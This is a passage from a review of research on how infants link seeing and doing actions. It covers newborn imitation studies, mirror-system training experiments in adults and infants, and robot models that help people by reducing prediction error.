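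The evidence on timing fits the model better. Kawai and colleagues cite a report that 5-month-olds have difficulty telling a live image of themselves from one delayed by 2 seconds. This difficulty would correspond to a ψ of perhaps 0.5 in the earlier table of blur weights. The model can't represent an infant whose vision is fairly sharp in space but blurred in time, because a single clock controls both kinds of blur. The team didn't test whether blurring time alone would still produce the mapping.

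Failing to notice a delay is also different from confusing oneself with someone else. In 1985 Lorraine Bahrick and John Watson showed 5-month-olds a live video of their own legs next to a video of another baby's. The infants looked longer at the other baby's legs, which did not move in time with their own. A delayed video of an infant's legs still repeats the infant's own movements, while another baby's kicks differ in both timing and form. The experimenter in the 2012 robot study was more like the other baby because he chose his gestures at random. Infants who miss a 2-second delay may therefore still be able to distinguish themselves from a partner like him.

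If infants can separate their own movements from another's by 5 months, the theory requires the link to form before then. That leaves little time for reaching and grasping, which only begin at about 3 months. Waving and kicking start earlier, so the theory could still explain links for simple movements like those. It is harder to apply to the hand actions for which mirror neurons are best known.

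An infant with blurred vision can still have a bodily sense of self. A baby lying still can feel that her arms are at rest, even if seeing someone else raise an arm activates her own command for that movement. The Osaka robot's only sense was vision, so it could not have felt whether its own arms were at rest.

If a baby's sense of her own body affects how she sorts what she sees, she could use the fact that she is lying still to put her father's arm in a separate visual category, and the shared category that the theory needs would never form. Filippetti's newborns combined sight with touch, which suggests that the senses interact. The version of the theory that best fits this evidence is the narrower claim that young infants' vision does not sort movements by who makes them. That might be enough to produce a mapping, but it is not enough for Nagai's account of early helping. In that account,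 the infant acts on another person's failed reach because she does not differentiate self from other at all, whereas an infant who can feel that her arm hasn't moved has some evidence that the failure was not hers.

### What newborn imitation would show

Newborns have had little chance to learn how the actions they see map onto their own. If they can imitate, that would suggest the mapping is inborn, and if they can't, it may be learned.

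| What newborns might do | Inborn mapping | Learned mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Copy several gestures, each more often than they make it in response to anything else | Strong support | Hard to explain, especially for parts of the body they can't see |
| Copy tongue protrusion only | Some support, though for one link and not a general code | Could still explain all the other links |
| Put out their tongues at any lively face | No support | No difficulty |
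| Show no consistent pattern | Loses its main evidence, but could still mature after birth | Fits, without favouring imitation by parents, self-observation or blurred vision |

Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported the first of these results in 1977. Their first experiment used six infants. According to *Enactivism and neonatal imitation*, the infants were 12 to 17 days old and first saw a passive face for 90 seconds. An adult then made a gesture, such as putting out his tongue, opening his mouth or pushing out his lips, four times in 15 seconds, and the infant had 20 seconds to respond. Six students watched the videos without knowing which gesture the infant had seen, and ranked the gestures by how likely the infant was to be imitating each one. Their rankings matched the gestures the infants had seen more often than chance would predict.

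Many psychologists took this as proof that people are born with a solution to the correspondence problem. Simpson, Paukner and Ferrari still consider the evidence strong and think researchers can learn about the early mirror neuron system from newborn imitation.

Sceptics offered a simpler explanation, that babies may put out their tongues because an adult's moving tongue excites them. Jones (2012) points out in *Human Toddlers’ Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors Provide No Evidence* that babies do this in response to many exciting sights, sounds and touches. To tell imitation from excitement, researchers have to show that babies put out their tongues more at a tongue than at something equally interesting.

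### Eleven demonstrations, four ages

In the largest attempt to do this, reported in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016) tested infants in Australia at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks of age. They recruited 106 infants and used 64 in the analysis across ages. They had planned to see whether early imitation was associated with later social skills, not to debunk the effect.

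Each infant saw eleven demonstrations, lasting a minute each:

- four facial gestures: tongue protrusion, mouth opening, a happy face and a sad face
- two hand gestures: pointing out an index finger and grasping
- three sounds: "mmm", "eee" and a click
- two objects that moved somewhat like a face: a spoon coming out of a tube and a box opening

The experimenter alternated between 15 seconds of demonstration and 15 seconds of keeping still. The team counted how often the infants made each of the nine human gestures during every demonstration, so it could compare how often they made a gesture during its matching demonstration and during ten others.

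None of the nine gestures was more frequent after its own demonstration than after all of the others. Infants made happy faces more often at an adult saying "mmm" than at an adult with a happy face. Tongue protrusion came closest to imitation. Across the four ages, infants put out their tongues more often when an adult did so than when they saw the objects, the hands or the speaking faces, but not significantly more often than when they saw an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face.

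The team found apparent imitation at 1 week and at 9 weeks when it compared tongue protrusion only with mouth opening, as many earlier studies had, but found none at any age when it used the happy face instead. In *Imitation*, Heyes (2016) took the study as showing that humans learn to imitate.

### What should a tongue be compared with?

Thirteen researchers who had worked on newborn imitation, including Meltzoff and Murray, disagreed. Their *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, published in 2018, listed eleven flaws in the study's design, some of them serious. Newborns can't produce an "eee" sound, so they could not have imitated it. Oostenbroek's team tested some babies while they were drowsy, and held babies on an adult's lap, where they may have felt unsteady. Eleven demonstrations are a lot for a newborn, and only 25 infants completed all of them at all four ages.

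Other objections are less convincing. Meltzoff and colleagues say that 30 seconds of demonstration is too short. They cite a review in which every study with at least 60 seconds of demonstration found imitation, but only 31% of those with 40 seconds or less did. However, the first 1977 experiment showed gestures in 15-second bursts and gave infants only 20 seconds to respond.

They also re-analysed the tongue protrusion data, comparing the tongue demonstration with the average of the other ten rather than with each one separately. At every age, infants stuck out their tongues significantly more in response to the tongue demonstration than to the others. The effect size d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores) was between 0.24 and 0.40. The 25 infants with complete data stuck out their tongues at a rate of 0.75 times per 15 seconds in response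 to the tongue demonstration and 0.41 times in response to the others.

The average of ten demonstrations is a poor comparison, however, if infants respond to lively, silent faces in general. Suppose that they put out their tongues 0.7 times per 15 seconds at any of the four silent facial gestures and 0.4 times at everything else. The average for the ten comparisons is then

(3 × 0.7 + 7 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.49

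and infants who imitate nothing appear to imitate tongue protrusion, with 0.7 against 0.49. The objects, hands and speaking faces pull the average down.

Oostenbroek and colleagues' standard has the opposite fault because it requires a significant difference from all ten demonstrations. If the effect is real and each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting it, ten independent comparisons would all succeed only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The true probability would be higher because every comparison uses the same scores for the tongue demonstration, but the standard would still miss many real effects. Meltzoff and colleagues make a similar point about 9-week-olds, who showed a significant difference in nine of the ten comparisons.

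The informative comparison is with the other three silent facial gestures. Infants stuck out their tongues more when an adult did so in 39 of the 40 comparisons across the four ages, so the same must be true of at least eleven of the twelve comparisons with these gestures. This hints at a small, specific effect, but the evidence is weak because the twelve comparisons share the same infants and most of the differences could be tiny. Still, as Oostenbroek and colleagues acknowledge, a general response to faces does not explain everything, since infants stuck out their tongues less at adults who said "mmm" and "eee", even though those adults were also moving their faces.

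In any case, the re-analysis supports one gesture. It does not show the general matching ability that Meltzoff and Moore's theory describes.

### Pooling forty years of studies

*Does neonatal imitation exist?*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, pooled published and unpublished results, combining 336 effect sizes from 26 papers on infants up to 6 weeks old. The average effect was d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.96. Taken at face value, this is fairly large, and well above the 0.24 to 0.40 in Meltzoff and colleagues' re-analysis of the largest study.

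The results varied widely between studies. Davis and colleagues tested thirteen features of method that earlier reviews had called important, such as how long the demonstration lasted, how the adult held the infant and whether the infant had already seen the experimenter's face. None of these explained the variation, but the institution of the researcher in charge did. Six of the sixteen research groups consistently found imitation.

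The small, imprecise studies also tended to report the largest effects. One would expect this if small studies that found no effect went unpublished. It could also happen if the small studies were more careful, although the thirteen features provide no evidence of that.

Davis and colleagues say that newborn imitation may be real but depend on some unrecorded detail that certain laboratories get right, or that it may be an artefact of flexible analysis and selective publication. Their tests can't exclude the first possibility, because over half of the studies didn't report whether infants had seen the experimenter beforehand, and 26 papers are too few to reliably detect the influence of any one feature. All seven authors had also worked on the 2016 study, so they were not neutral. Still, defenders of newborn imitation had themselves used the tested features to explain failures to replicate,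 and the failures were not associated with those features.

The evidence from monkeys is no clearer. Some researchers have reported that newborn macaques copy facial gestures, but Davis and colleagues cite a later analysis that covered all 163 animals in the published studies and found no significant evidence of this.

### Testing in the first days of life

Another defence is that researchers have tested infants too late. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* argues that most studies with negative results tested infants older than a week, while the vast majority of first-week studies had positive results. If imitation faded after the first week, Oostenbroek and colleagues would have missed it, since their youngest infants were 11 days old on average. But Meltzoff and Moore originally reported imitation in infants who were older still.

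Simsir, Engur and Yılmaz recently tested 27 full-term infants and 23 born slightly early, all within 72 hours of birth. The people scoring the videos did not know which gesture the infant had seen, and the order of gestures was balanced. Both groups stuck out their tongues more when shown a tongue sticking out than when shown an open mouth. The blind scoring and balanced order are improvements in method, but mouth opening was the only comparison. In the Australian data, infants appeared to imitate tongue protrusion when it was compared with mouth opening, but not when the team compared it with a happy face instead.

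Newborns also respond to faces with mouth movements that don't imitate a particular gesture. Guellai and Streri (2022), in *Mouth Movements as Possible Cues of Social Interest at Birth*, found that newborns moved their mouths more after watching a talking face than a silent one. The researchers interpret these movements as a sign of interest.

*Individual differences in neonatal “imitation” fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) reports that the babies who imitate most as newborns are not ahead in social behaviour later on. This counts against the idea that newborn imitation is the foundation of later social understanding, but it may mean only that the measure is unreliable. In the 2016 study, an infant's tongue protrusions at one age hardly predicted her tongue protrusions at another, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.28, and a score that unstable could not predict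 much else.

The best supported result is therefore that newborns stick out their tongues somewhat more when they see a protruding tongue than when they see most other things. A single inborn link between seeing and making that movement could easily explain this, as could a general response to interesting faces. Showing that newborns have a general inborn code for imitation would require evidence that they copy other gestures too, and that evidence is weak. These findings don't directly support the blurred-vision model, but they make its inability to explain tongue movements less of a problem.

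### Toddlers and a bent elbow

Movements that infants can see themselves make test the Osaka model more directly. Jones asked 160 children between 14 and 31 months old to copy an adult who bent her elbow by raising her forearm, then knocked a plastic cup with the elbow. Toddlers bend their elbows every time they put food in their mouths, and they have often watched themselves do it. By their second year, both self-observation and blurred vision should have linked the sight of a bending arm to the command for bending one.

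The children saw the actions 18 times, nine from the experimenter and nine from a parent, and the adults encouraged them to join in. Only 65 of the 160 ever raised a forearm as the adult had, and almost none of those under 2 did. Most children did not do this until well into their third year. Nearly all were willing to take part, since 158 did something with the cup. Younger children usually hit it with a hand, and slightly older ones tried to reproduce the adult's posture but got it wrong.

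Jones argues that neither an inborn mapping nor learned mirror neurons would be enough to produce imitation. She thinks imitation depends on a set of abilities that develop at different rates, including knowledge of one's own body. Almost all of the children who knew the word "elbow" copied both actions, while very few of the others did, but older children would be likely to do better at both knowing the word and copying the actions.

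The toddlers in this study may still have had the mapping. The sight of a bent elbow may excite the right command too weakly to produce a movement, or a child may care more about hitting the cup than about how she hits it. Jones ran a second experiment without the cup to see whether it was a distraction. But the Osaka robots needed only the mapping to call up the right command from the sight of a gesture, and toddlers clearly need more than that.

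Her design also varied viewpoint, since the experimenter sat across the table and the parent sat beside the child. If children rely on visual likeness to copy, the parent's arm should have been easier to copy because it looks more like the child's own. But children were no more likely to start copying with the parent than with the experimenter. The experimenter went first, however, so children who had already copied her may have hidden any advantage of sitting side by side.

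In *Longitudinal evidence that infants develop their imitation abilities by being imitated* (2023), Essler, Becher and colleagues followed infants over time and found support for Heyes's explanation of how children learn to imitate. Markus Paulus, a co-author, said in LMU's *Origin of cultural learning* that the ability to imitate is "itself a product of cultural learning", and in particular of interaction between parents and children. The evidence comes from infancy, when the learning would take place, but parents who imitate their babies more may also talk to them more, play with them more or share genes with them that make both more inclined to imitate. Separating these possibilities requires an experiment that changes what people see while they move.

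## Training experiments on mirror responses in adults and infants

If the self-other mapping comes from experience, it should change when people see something different while they move. Several groups have tested this, and the results are clearest in adults.

### Moving the wrong finger

Catmur, Walsh and Heyes (2007), in *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System*, taught people to move one finger when they saw a different one move. They first used the magnetic-pulse method to measure the ordinary mirror effect, in which seeing a finger move enlarges the twitch in the observer's muscle for the same finger. They tested 44 people and kept the 16 who showed this effect most clearly.

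Eight of the 16 then practised moving whichever finger they saw move on a screen. The other eight had counter-mirror training, moving the index finger when they saw a little finger move and the little finger when they saw an index finger move. Each group did 864 trials in one session. A day later, the first group's twitches followed the same pattern as before, but the counter-mirror group's pattern had reversed, so that seeing a little finger move now brought larger twitches in the index finger's muscle.

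Both groups had seen and made each movement equally often, so only the pairing of sight and movement can explain the difference between the groups. That difference was significant (p = 0.016), unlike the one in Copete and colleagues' iCub experiment. Because participants were chosen for unusually strong mirror effects, their scores would tend to be closer to average on a second test. This would weaken the effect in both groups but not reverse it.

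The speed of the reversal suggests something about how people learn. Adults have watched their own fingers for decades, and each finger had only about 432 mismatched trials. A learner that simply adds up coincidences, as the program in the blurred-vision model does, would need about as many mismatched trials as it had ever had matching ones. A learner that corrects its errors can change much faster:

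new strength = old strength + 0.01 × (target − old strength)

With a learning rate of 0.01, an old link with a strength of 1 and a new target of 0 falls to 0.99⁴³², or about 0.01, after 432 trials. The learning rate is only an illustration, but under any rule of this kind, the speed of forgetting does not depend on how long the learner has practised.

The training may also have suppressed the old link without erasing it. In the last block of trials, the counter-mirror group still took 415 milliseconds to respond, compared with an average of 275 for the other group. They may have needed some of the extra time to remember the rule, but some may reflect a lingering tendency to move the matching finger.

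### Hands and feet in a scanner

Muscle twitches don't show which part of the brain has changed. The reversal could have come from areas that learn arbitrary rules, such as stopping at a red light, while the mirror areas stayed the same. To examine the mirror areas, Catmur, Gillmeister and colleagues used similar training with hands and feet, then scanned people's brains (*Through the looking glass*, 2008).

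Ten people practised raising a hand when they saw a raised hand and a foot when they saw a raised foot. Ten others did the opposite. Both groups trained for about 45 minutes a day for three days, 1,152 trials in all, and went into the scanner a day after the last session. In the scanner, they first kept still and watched hands and feet. They learned only afterwards that they would also have to perform movements, so they had little reason to prepare any while watching.

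The team looked at four areas, premotor and parietal on each side of the brain, that were active both when people in the matching group watched actions and when they performed them. All four areas responded more to the sight of hands than of feet in the matching group, and more to feet in the counter-mirror group. The difference between the groups was significant in every area (p-values from 0.004 to 0.018).

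Catmur and colleagues explain the result by assuming that these areas contain more neurons for moving the hand than for moving the foot. In their account, the sight of a foot excites the hand neurons after counter-mirror training, so the whole area responds more to feet. The inference is reasonable, but the scans can't confirm it, because each point in the image combines the activity of a huge number of neurons and the team found no separate zones for watching hands and watching feet. The team also didn't scan participants before training, so the evidence for a change comes from comparing two randomly assigned groups of ten.

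### Can retraining show how the mapping began?

Training could change an adult's mapping even if the mapping was present at birth. Similarly, newborns have a reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns, yet this reflex changes substantially in adults who spend weeks wearing goggles that swap left and right.

Catmur and colleagues describe an experiment that would settle the matter. An infant would grow up unable to see her own actions, with no mirrors or adults who imitate her, and would see feet move whenever she moved her hands. Their theory predicts that she would develop a counter-mirror system. They call the experiment "cruel" and tested adults instead. *The functions of imitative behaviour in humans* draws the same conclusion about such an infant from the finger study, but someone who believes the mapping is inborn would dispute this step from adults to infants.

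Associative theorists have two replies. One, which de Klerk and colleagues take from Heyes, is that an inborn mechanism that evolved because it was useful should withstand ordinary variation in an infant's surroundings. If the mapping varies with how much a mother imitates her baby, it looks more like something the baby learned. This argument applies better to studies of parents than to counter-mirror training, which goes well beyond ordinary variation. The eye reflex also shows that a useful inborn mechanism can be quite easy to adjust.

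The more persuasive reply is that learning can produce mirror-like responses that no one could have inherited. Some neurons in monkeys respond both to tearing paper and to the sound of paper tearing, and paper did not exist when monkeys evolved. In *fMRI Evidence of 'Mirror' Responses to Geometric Shapes*, Press and colleagues trained people by pairing geometric shapes with hand actions and found mirror-like responses to the shapes. If ordinary learning can explain the responses to shapes and paper, the claim that grasping relies on an inborn mechanism needs separate evidence. Newborn imitation was supposed to be that evidence, but it is weak.

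People who gain their sight late offer a more direct test, because they have moved their hands for years without seeing them clearly. McKyton, Ben-Zion and Zohary reported in 2018 that newly sighted people did not imitate automatically. This result fits a learned mapping, but it could also fit an inborn mapping that decays without use. Nor can it distinguish between the learning accounts, because these people had lacked clear views of both themselves and others.

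### Mittens and treadmills

Researchers can't apply magnetic pulses to infants' brains or train them for a thousand trials, so infant studies are less direct. In the 2005 study by Sommerville, Woodward and Needham, which one of the iCub models imitated, infants wore mittens with Velcro palms that let them pick up toys. The study then measured how long the infants looked at someone else's reaches. It shows that acting changed what the infants noticed, but not that seeing a reach activated their own motor command for reaching.

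Later experiments have made the mitten results harder to interpret. In 2014 Gerson and Woodward found an effect in infants who had used the mittens but none in infants who had only watched someone else use them, so extra viewing is an unlikely explanation. But the effect carried over only to toys the infants had handled. Other researchers have suggested that successful grabbing teaches infants that reaches are aimed at objects, or that actions have clear results. An infant could use such knowledge without self-other mapping.

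In *Baby steps*, De Klerk, Johnson and colleagues (2014) came closer to testing the mapping itself. They held 7- to 9-month-olds who could not yet walk over a slowly moving treadmill, which makes infants step. While stepping, ten infants saw their own legs live on a large screen, and ten saw a recording of another infant's legs. All wore a tutu-like skirt so that they couldn't look down at their own legs. Eleven more infants did not step and only watched the test videos.

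The team calculated contingency as in the earlier table of arm movements. It averaged 0.59 with the live view and 0.00 with the recording. Before and after training, the infants watched videos of other infants stepping while scalp electrodes recorded a rhythm that weakens when the sensorimotor cortex becomes active.

Activation rose across the infants as a whole, and the change did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.41). The infants who saw their own legs did not show the greatest increase, which they should have if contingency builds the mapping. Even the infants who had never stepped fit the general pattern, so watching the same videos twice may have been enough to increase activation.

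Within the live-view group, infants with higher contingency showed more activation after training. The study's abstract emphasizes this result, but it comes from ten infants, and its p-value rose from 0.024 to 0.097 when the team moved one outlying point closer to the rest. Contingency in this group also depended on how often the infant looked at the screen while stepping, so an attentive baby would score higher and might also respond more strongly to any video.

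The null result is not strong evidence against learning either. With ten infants in each of two groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. The infants took about 300 steps on average, fewer than half the number of trials adults do in training studies, and the contingency was weaker.

### How well does the link between acting and perceiving hold up?

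In *Advances in understanding the perception-production link* (2025), Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff review 25 years of such work and reject the strong view that infants must have performed an action themselves to understand someone else performing it. Eight-month-olds who can't walk can show sensorimotor activation when they watch walking. In another study, 8-month-olds showed it while watching a finger-and-thumb grip, although none of them used that grip in the laboratory.

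They also argue that acting makes a difference. Infants who can reach across their bodies, grip precisely or walk tend to anticipate those actions in others better than infants of the same age who can't. This agrees with Kanakogi and Itakura's results on grasping. But acting also lets an infant see her own hands and learn what actions achieve, so it is hard to attribute the benefit to a motor command.

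Their account of the treadmill study is more favourable than its results. They mention the overall increase and the association with contingency but omit that the groups did not differ. They sensibly propose that researchers gently prevent an infant from making a movement she already knows and test whether she becomes worse at perceiving it. If the motor command contributes to perception, restraining her hand should impair her perception of hand movements more than her perception of foot movements.

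### Mothers who imitate, and a toy mirror

For facial movements, Heyes's account depends mostly on other people. In their mimicry study, de Klerk and colleagues filmed 27 mothers playing with their 4-month-olds and counted how often each mother copied her baby's facial movements within 3 seconds. On average, mothers copied about a third of the movements. The babies also watched videos of women moving their eyebrows or mouths, while electrodes on the babies' faces picked up muscle activity too slight to see.

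Babies whose mothers imitated them more also mimicked the women's faces more (r = 0.39, p = 0.043). They did not mimic hand movements more, so a general tendency to copy doesn't explain the result. However, a mother's imitation of mouth movements correlated at least as strongly with her baby's eyebrow mimicry (r = 0.46) as with the baby's mouth mimicry (r = 0.41). A mapping that links the sight of each movement to the motor command for that movement should produce a stronger correlation with mouth mimicry, but the sample is too small to establish which correlation is really larger.

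The study looked for the equivalent with hands, where watching oneself should matter. Infants who looked at their own hands more did not show reliably more hand mimicry (r = 0.11). The team found a difference only when it divided the infants into high and low lookers, and that difference was marginal (p = 0.063).

Rayson and colleagues reported in 2017 that mothers' imitation of their infants' facial expressions at 2 months predicted the infants' motor activation at 9 months, when they watched others make those expressions. Because the imitation came first, the later activation is unlikely to have caused it. Shared genes could still explain the link. So could differences between babies, if those with livelier faces encourage their mothers to imitate them and would have developed strong motor responses anyway.

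A randomized trial can exclude these explanations. Richmond, Parrett and colleagues (2026), in *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation*, gave 4-month-olds a toy book to play with every day for two weeks. Half of the infants got a book with a usable mirror, while the others got one with the mirror held closed by Velcro. Parents reported that the first group looked at their reflections for about 18 minutes a day and the second for about 7.

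Afterwards, the mirror group showed more sensorimotor activation over the right side of the brain when watching other infants' faces, but they did not mimic those faces more. Neither group showed reliable mimicry before or after, so the trial may have had little chance of detecting an improvement.

The brain result also needs to be replicated. Of the 52 infants in that analysis, 34 had no usable recording from before the training, so the team substituted their group's average, as planned. The planned test of whether the groups changed differently then fell just short of significance (p = 0.052). An unplanned comparison of the recordings made after training did find a difference between the groups (p = 0.019). More time in front of the mirror did not reliably predict a greater change. The trial is still the best causal evidence in infants that seeing oneself move plays a role in mirror responses.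 It does not establish whether the additional activation represents the matching facial command or a general readiness to move the face.

### What researchers now think mirror neurons do

Even a well-established mapping may do less than early enthusiasts hoped. In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* (2022), Heyes and Catmur review a decade of research and conclude that mirror areas contribute to low-level processing of actions, such as telling one type of grip from another, but not to inferring what a person intends. Their evidence comes from patterns of activity in brain scans, patients with brain damage and brain stimulation studies.

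Claims about the role of mirror neurons in speech have also become more modest. According to Quanta Magazine, one critic argued that the data rule out any strong version of the theory that people perceive speech through mirror neurons. He later publicly debated the point with Vittorio Gallese, one of the discoverers of mirror neurons.

The way a person grips a cup may indicate whether they are going to drink from it or put it away, so a brain area that distinguishes grips could help other areas work out the person's intention. But Nagai's account of helping requires the observer to anticipate the outcome of someone else's action, and these findings give no reason to think that the mapping does this alone.

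### Is blur or indistinction the source?

The adult experiments show that a person can acquire a new link between seeing and doing without blurred vision or self-other indistinction. The participants saw clear pictures on a screen and had no reason to mistake the hand for their own. They learned because one movement reliably went with another, as Heyes's theory says. Infants could still acquire their first links through blurred vision. But the blurred-vision model's rules nearly guarantee that an early link will persist whatever the learner experiences later, and the adult experiments count against assuming this.

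Self-other indistinction could more easily have played a part in the infant experiments. In both the treadmill study and the mirror trial, infants saw their own bodies during training and other infants' bodies during the test. Any learning had to transfer from their own bodies to the others, which should be easier if the bodies look alike. Richmond and colleagues chose infant faces for their videos partly for this reason. But neither team varied how alike the bodies looked or tested whether the infants could tell them apart.

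The treadmill infants who watched a recording saw a partner whose movements were unrelated to their own, as the Osaka robot did. But skirts kept these infants from seeing their own legs, and in the Osaka model most of the learning comes from seeing oneself. Their results therefore can't test the blurred-vision theory.

In a modified version, each infant would see her own legs live on the screen, along with a recording of another infant's legs in striped stockings. For half of the infants, the video would be blurred enough to make the two pairs look alike. Suppose an infant looks at the screen 60% of the time, and the other infant steps half of the time, regardless of what the first infant does.

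| What she can register | When she steps | When she does not | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp video: her own legs stepping | 60% | 0% | +0.60 |
| Sharp video: the striped legs stepping | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Blurred video: some legs stepping | 60% | 30% | +0.30 |

Afterwards, all the infants would watch a sharp video of the striped legs. If blur helps create the mapping, the infants who trained with blurred video should show more sensorimotor activation. If a link to another person's movement requires that person to respond to the infant, blur should make no difference. A third group, trained on a blurred video of the striped legs alone, would show whether blur has some other effect, such as making the later sharp video more interesting.

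Delaying the live view by 2 seconds would test for blur in time. Infants too young to notice the delay should learn almost as well from the delayed view as from a live one, while older infants should learn less from it. The treadmill would have to start and stop irregularly, because during steady stepping the delayed view of one step would coincide with the next step.

Researchers would need to measure self-other indistinction separately, because an infant can see two pairs of legs as alike and still know from their timing which pair is hers. During the blurred training, they could show her legs and the other infant's on opposite sides of the screen and record where she looks. The 5-month-olds in Bahrick and Watson's study preferred to look at the legs that did not move with their own. If infants with this preference still formed the link, visual likeness would be enough to explain it without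 self-other confusion.

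## Robots that help in order to reduce prediction error

Nagai's account also has to explain how the link infants acquire between seeing and doing leads to helping. The Osaka group tried out its explanation in a program in 2014 and on a humanoid robot in 2016. In both cases, if a person gets stuck partway through a familiar action, the program carries out the next step.

### From a late action to an error

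*Prediction Error Minimization for Emergence of Altruistic Behavior* (Baraglia, Nagai and Asada, 2014) describes a program that receives symbols such as "reach for" and "ball" and arranges them in an action tree. The program has no camera or arm. The tree records which step followed which, how long each usually took and which objects were present. It covers six kinds of step (reaching, grasping, opening, closing, putting and carrying) and eight objects, including a ball, a closed box and an open closet.

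When somebody reaches for a ball, the program looks up what has followed this step before. It rules out any step whose objects are missing, so it won't predict that the person will put the ball in an open box if there is no open box. It picks the most likely of the remaining steps and calculates

error = β · P · (1 − e^(−O)) · (1 − e^(T − t))

where

- P is the probability of the predicted step, given the step the person has just made
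- O is the number of times the program has observed the predicted step
- T is the average duration of the person's current step
- t is the time since the program recognized that step
- β is 0 until t exceeds T, and 1 after that.

The program acts when the error exceeds 0.6, a threshold the team set by trial. If P is 0.8, O is 3 and the person is 2 seconds late, the error is 0.8 × 0.950 × 0.865, or about 0.66, so the program acts. If P is 0.5, the error can't reach 0.6, because the other terms are never greater than 1.

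The table gives the highest possible error for several values of P and O, and how late the person has to be before the program acts.

| P | O | Highest possible error | Lateness at which the program acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.9 seconds |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 3.0 seconds |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.76 | 1.6 seconds |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.51 | never |
| 0.5 | any number | 0.5 | never |

This is a cautious rule. If people have taken the ball to the box half the time and to the closet the other half, the program will do nothing, however long the person waits.

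The 2014 experiment does not address when a learner should act on an error and when it should change its prediction, because it separates training from testing. The program learns only from completed actions and then observes failed ones during testing, so it can reduce the error only by acting.

### Eight helpful acts out of 42

The team trained the program on 4 to 14 different actions. They then showed it actions that failed because an object was out of reach or something was in the way, such as a door that a person could not open while carrying a large object.

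The counts in brackets are inferred from the reported percentages, which match whole numbers out of 42 failed actions at every level of training.

| Training | Average highest error | Acted | Helped | Share of acts that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 actions, once each | 0.38 | 9.52% (4) | 0% (0) | 0% |
| 6 actions, twice each | 0.56 | 33.33% (14) | 7.14% (3) | 21% |
| 8 actions, twice each | 0.66 | 45.24% (19) | 11.90% (5) | 26% |
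| 12 actions, three times each | 0.77 | 49.99% (21) | 16.66% (7) | 33% |
| 14 actions, four times each | 0.76 | 54.76% (23) | 19.04% (8) | 35% |

With more experience, the program acted more often and sooner, and its average delay fell from 10.4 seconds to 3.6. The formula nearly guarantees this because the error grows with O. It was less obvious whether the acts would help, and even after the most training only about a third of them did.

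The program was much better at predicting than at helping. At the highest level, Baraglia and colleagues attribute 20% of the unhelpful acts to a wrong prediction and 80% to cases where the predicted step was not the one that would have helped. On the inferred counts, that is 3 and 12 of the 15 unhelpful acts, so the program predicted correctly in 20 of its 23 acts but helped in only 8. Perfect prediction under the same rule could have added at most three helpful acts.

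The team concludes that reducing prediction error can motivate altruistic behaviour without any reward. The experiment shows that a program designed to reduce prediction error sometimes helps. But the designers wrote that rule into the program, so we can't infer from the result whether infants have such a motive. The team also didn't compare the program with one that helped for some other reason.

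The experiment also provides little evidence about self-other indistinction. The program built its action tree entirely by watching others and did nothing itself during training, so it had no movements of its own to confuse with theirs. It could perform the step it expected from a person because the designers assumed a self-other mapping and used the same symbol for the person's action and the program's own, which they justified by pointing to mirror neurons. The experiment tested what might follow from that mapping.

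### Pushing a car for someone else

The later version learned from its own actions. In his doctoral thesis, *Prediction Error Minimization for the Emergence of Prosocial Helping Behavior*, Baraglia (2016) describes how an iCub robot tried pushing and covering both a toy car and a marker on a table. It could move the car but not cover it, and cover the marker but not move it. The robot stored only the actions that had a visible effect.

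Then a person sat down opposite the robot and reached for one of the objects without completing the action. In the scene Nagai describes, a man reaches out to push the car, but it is too far away. The prediction error rises, and the robot pushes the car for him.

Five people took part in ten trials. The robot completed the person's action in 80% of attempts to push the car and in all attempts to cover the marker. It started about 5 seconds after it recognized the reach. It did nothing when someone started to push the marker or cover the car, because it had never learned an effect for those actions.

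These success rates are far higher than in 2014, but the task was much easier because the robot had only two effective actions to choose from, and each was the right one for its object. The test was harder in another way because it used real images and real people. The robot coped both with participants who repeated their reach several times to get it to respond and with those who held their hand still.

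Baraglia also changed the rule for acting. He dropped the term with O and set the threshold at 60% of P instead of at 0.6. The robot now acts when

P · (1 − e^(T − t)) > 0.6 · P

and P cancels out. What remains is true whenever t − T is more than about 0.92 seconds. The predictor still determines what the robot does, but how confident it is no longer affects whether or when the robot acts. If two steps are equally likely, the robot picks one at random and goes ahead. In effect the error has become a timer. The iCub's error averaged only about 0.27 before it acted, so under the fixed threshold of 2014 it would never have moved.

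According to the thesis, the robot treats another's unfinished action as its own because of self-other indistinction, but this is again an assumption. The program finds a hand by its skin colour and classifies a reach by whether the hand is beside the object or in line with it. These criteria fit a reach from either side of the table, so the designers had already solved the part of the correspondence problem that the task involved. Neither experiment tests the whole path from indistinction to helping, because the blurred-vision robot learned a mapping but did not help anyone, and the iCub helped without having learned its mapping through self-other confusion.

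### Who ends up with the mug?

In the thesis, Baraglia also ran a simulation with symbols instead of images. The program performed up to six actions and then watched seven failed ones. Once it had experienced three actions, it helped more often than the 16.67% expected by chance, but many of its acts still didn't help.

Two of the reasons concern prediction. If a ball and a mug are close together, the program can't identify which one the person is reaching for. Even when it identifies the object, it may have learned several possible next steps. More training or sharper perception might fix these problems.

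The remaining reason is the perspective problem. Suppose a woman reaches for a mug and can't get to it. The program predicts that she will grasp it, so it grasps the mug itself. This removes the prediction error, because the expected grasp has taken place, but the woman still doesn't have the mug.

Of the seven failed actions, three were reaches that should have ended in a grasp. The other four were opening a closet, opening a box, moving a car and flipping a switch. Completing any of these four helps the person no matter who does it. Once a box is open, for example, a person holding a ball can put it inside. By this count, a program that always predicted correctly and copied the predicted step would help with only four of the seven. Baraglia counts an act as failed if it reduced the error but did not help the other person, so he also distinguishes error reduction from helping.

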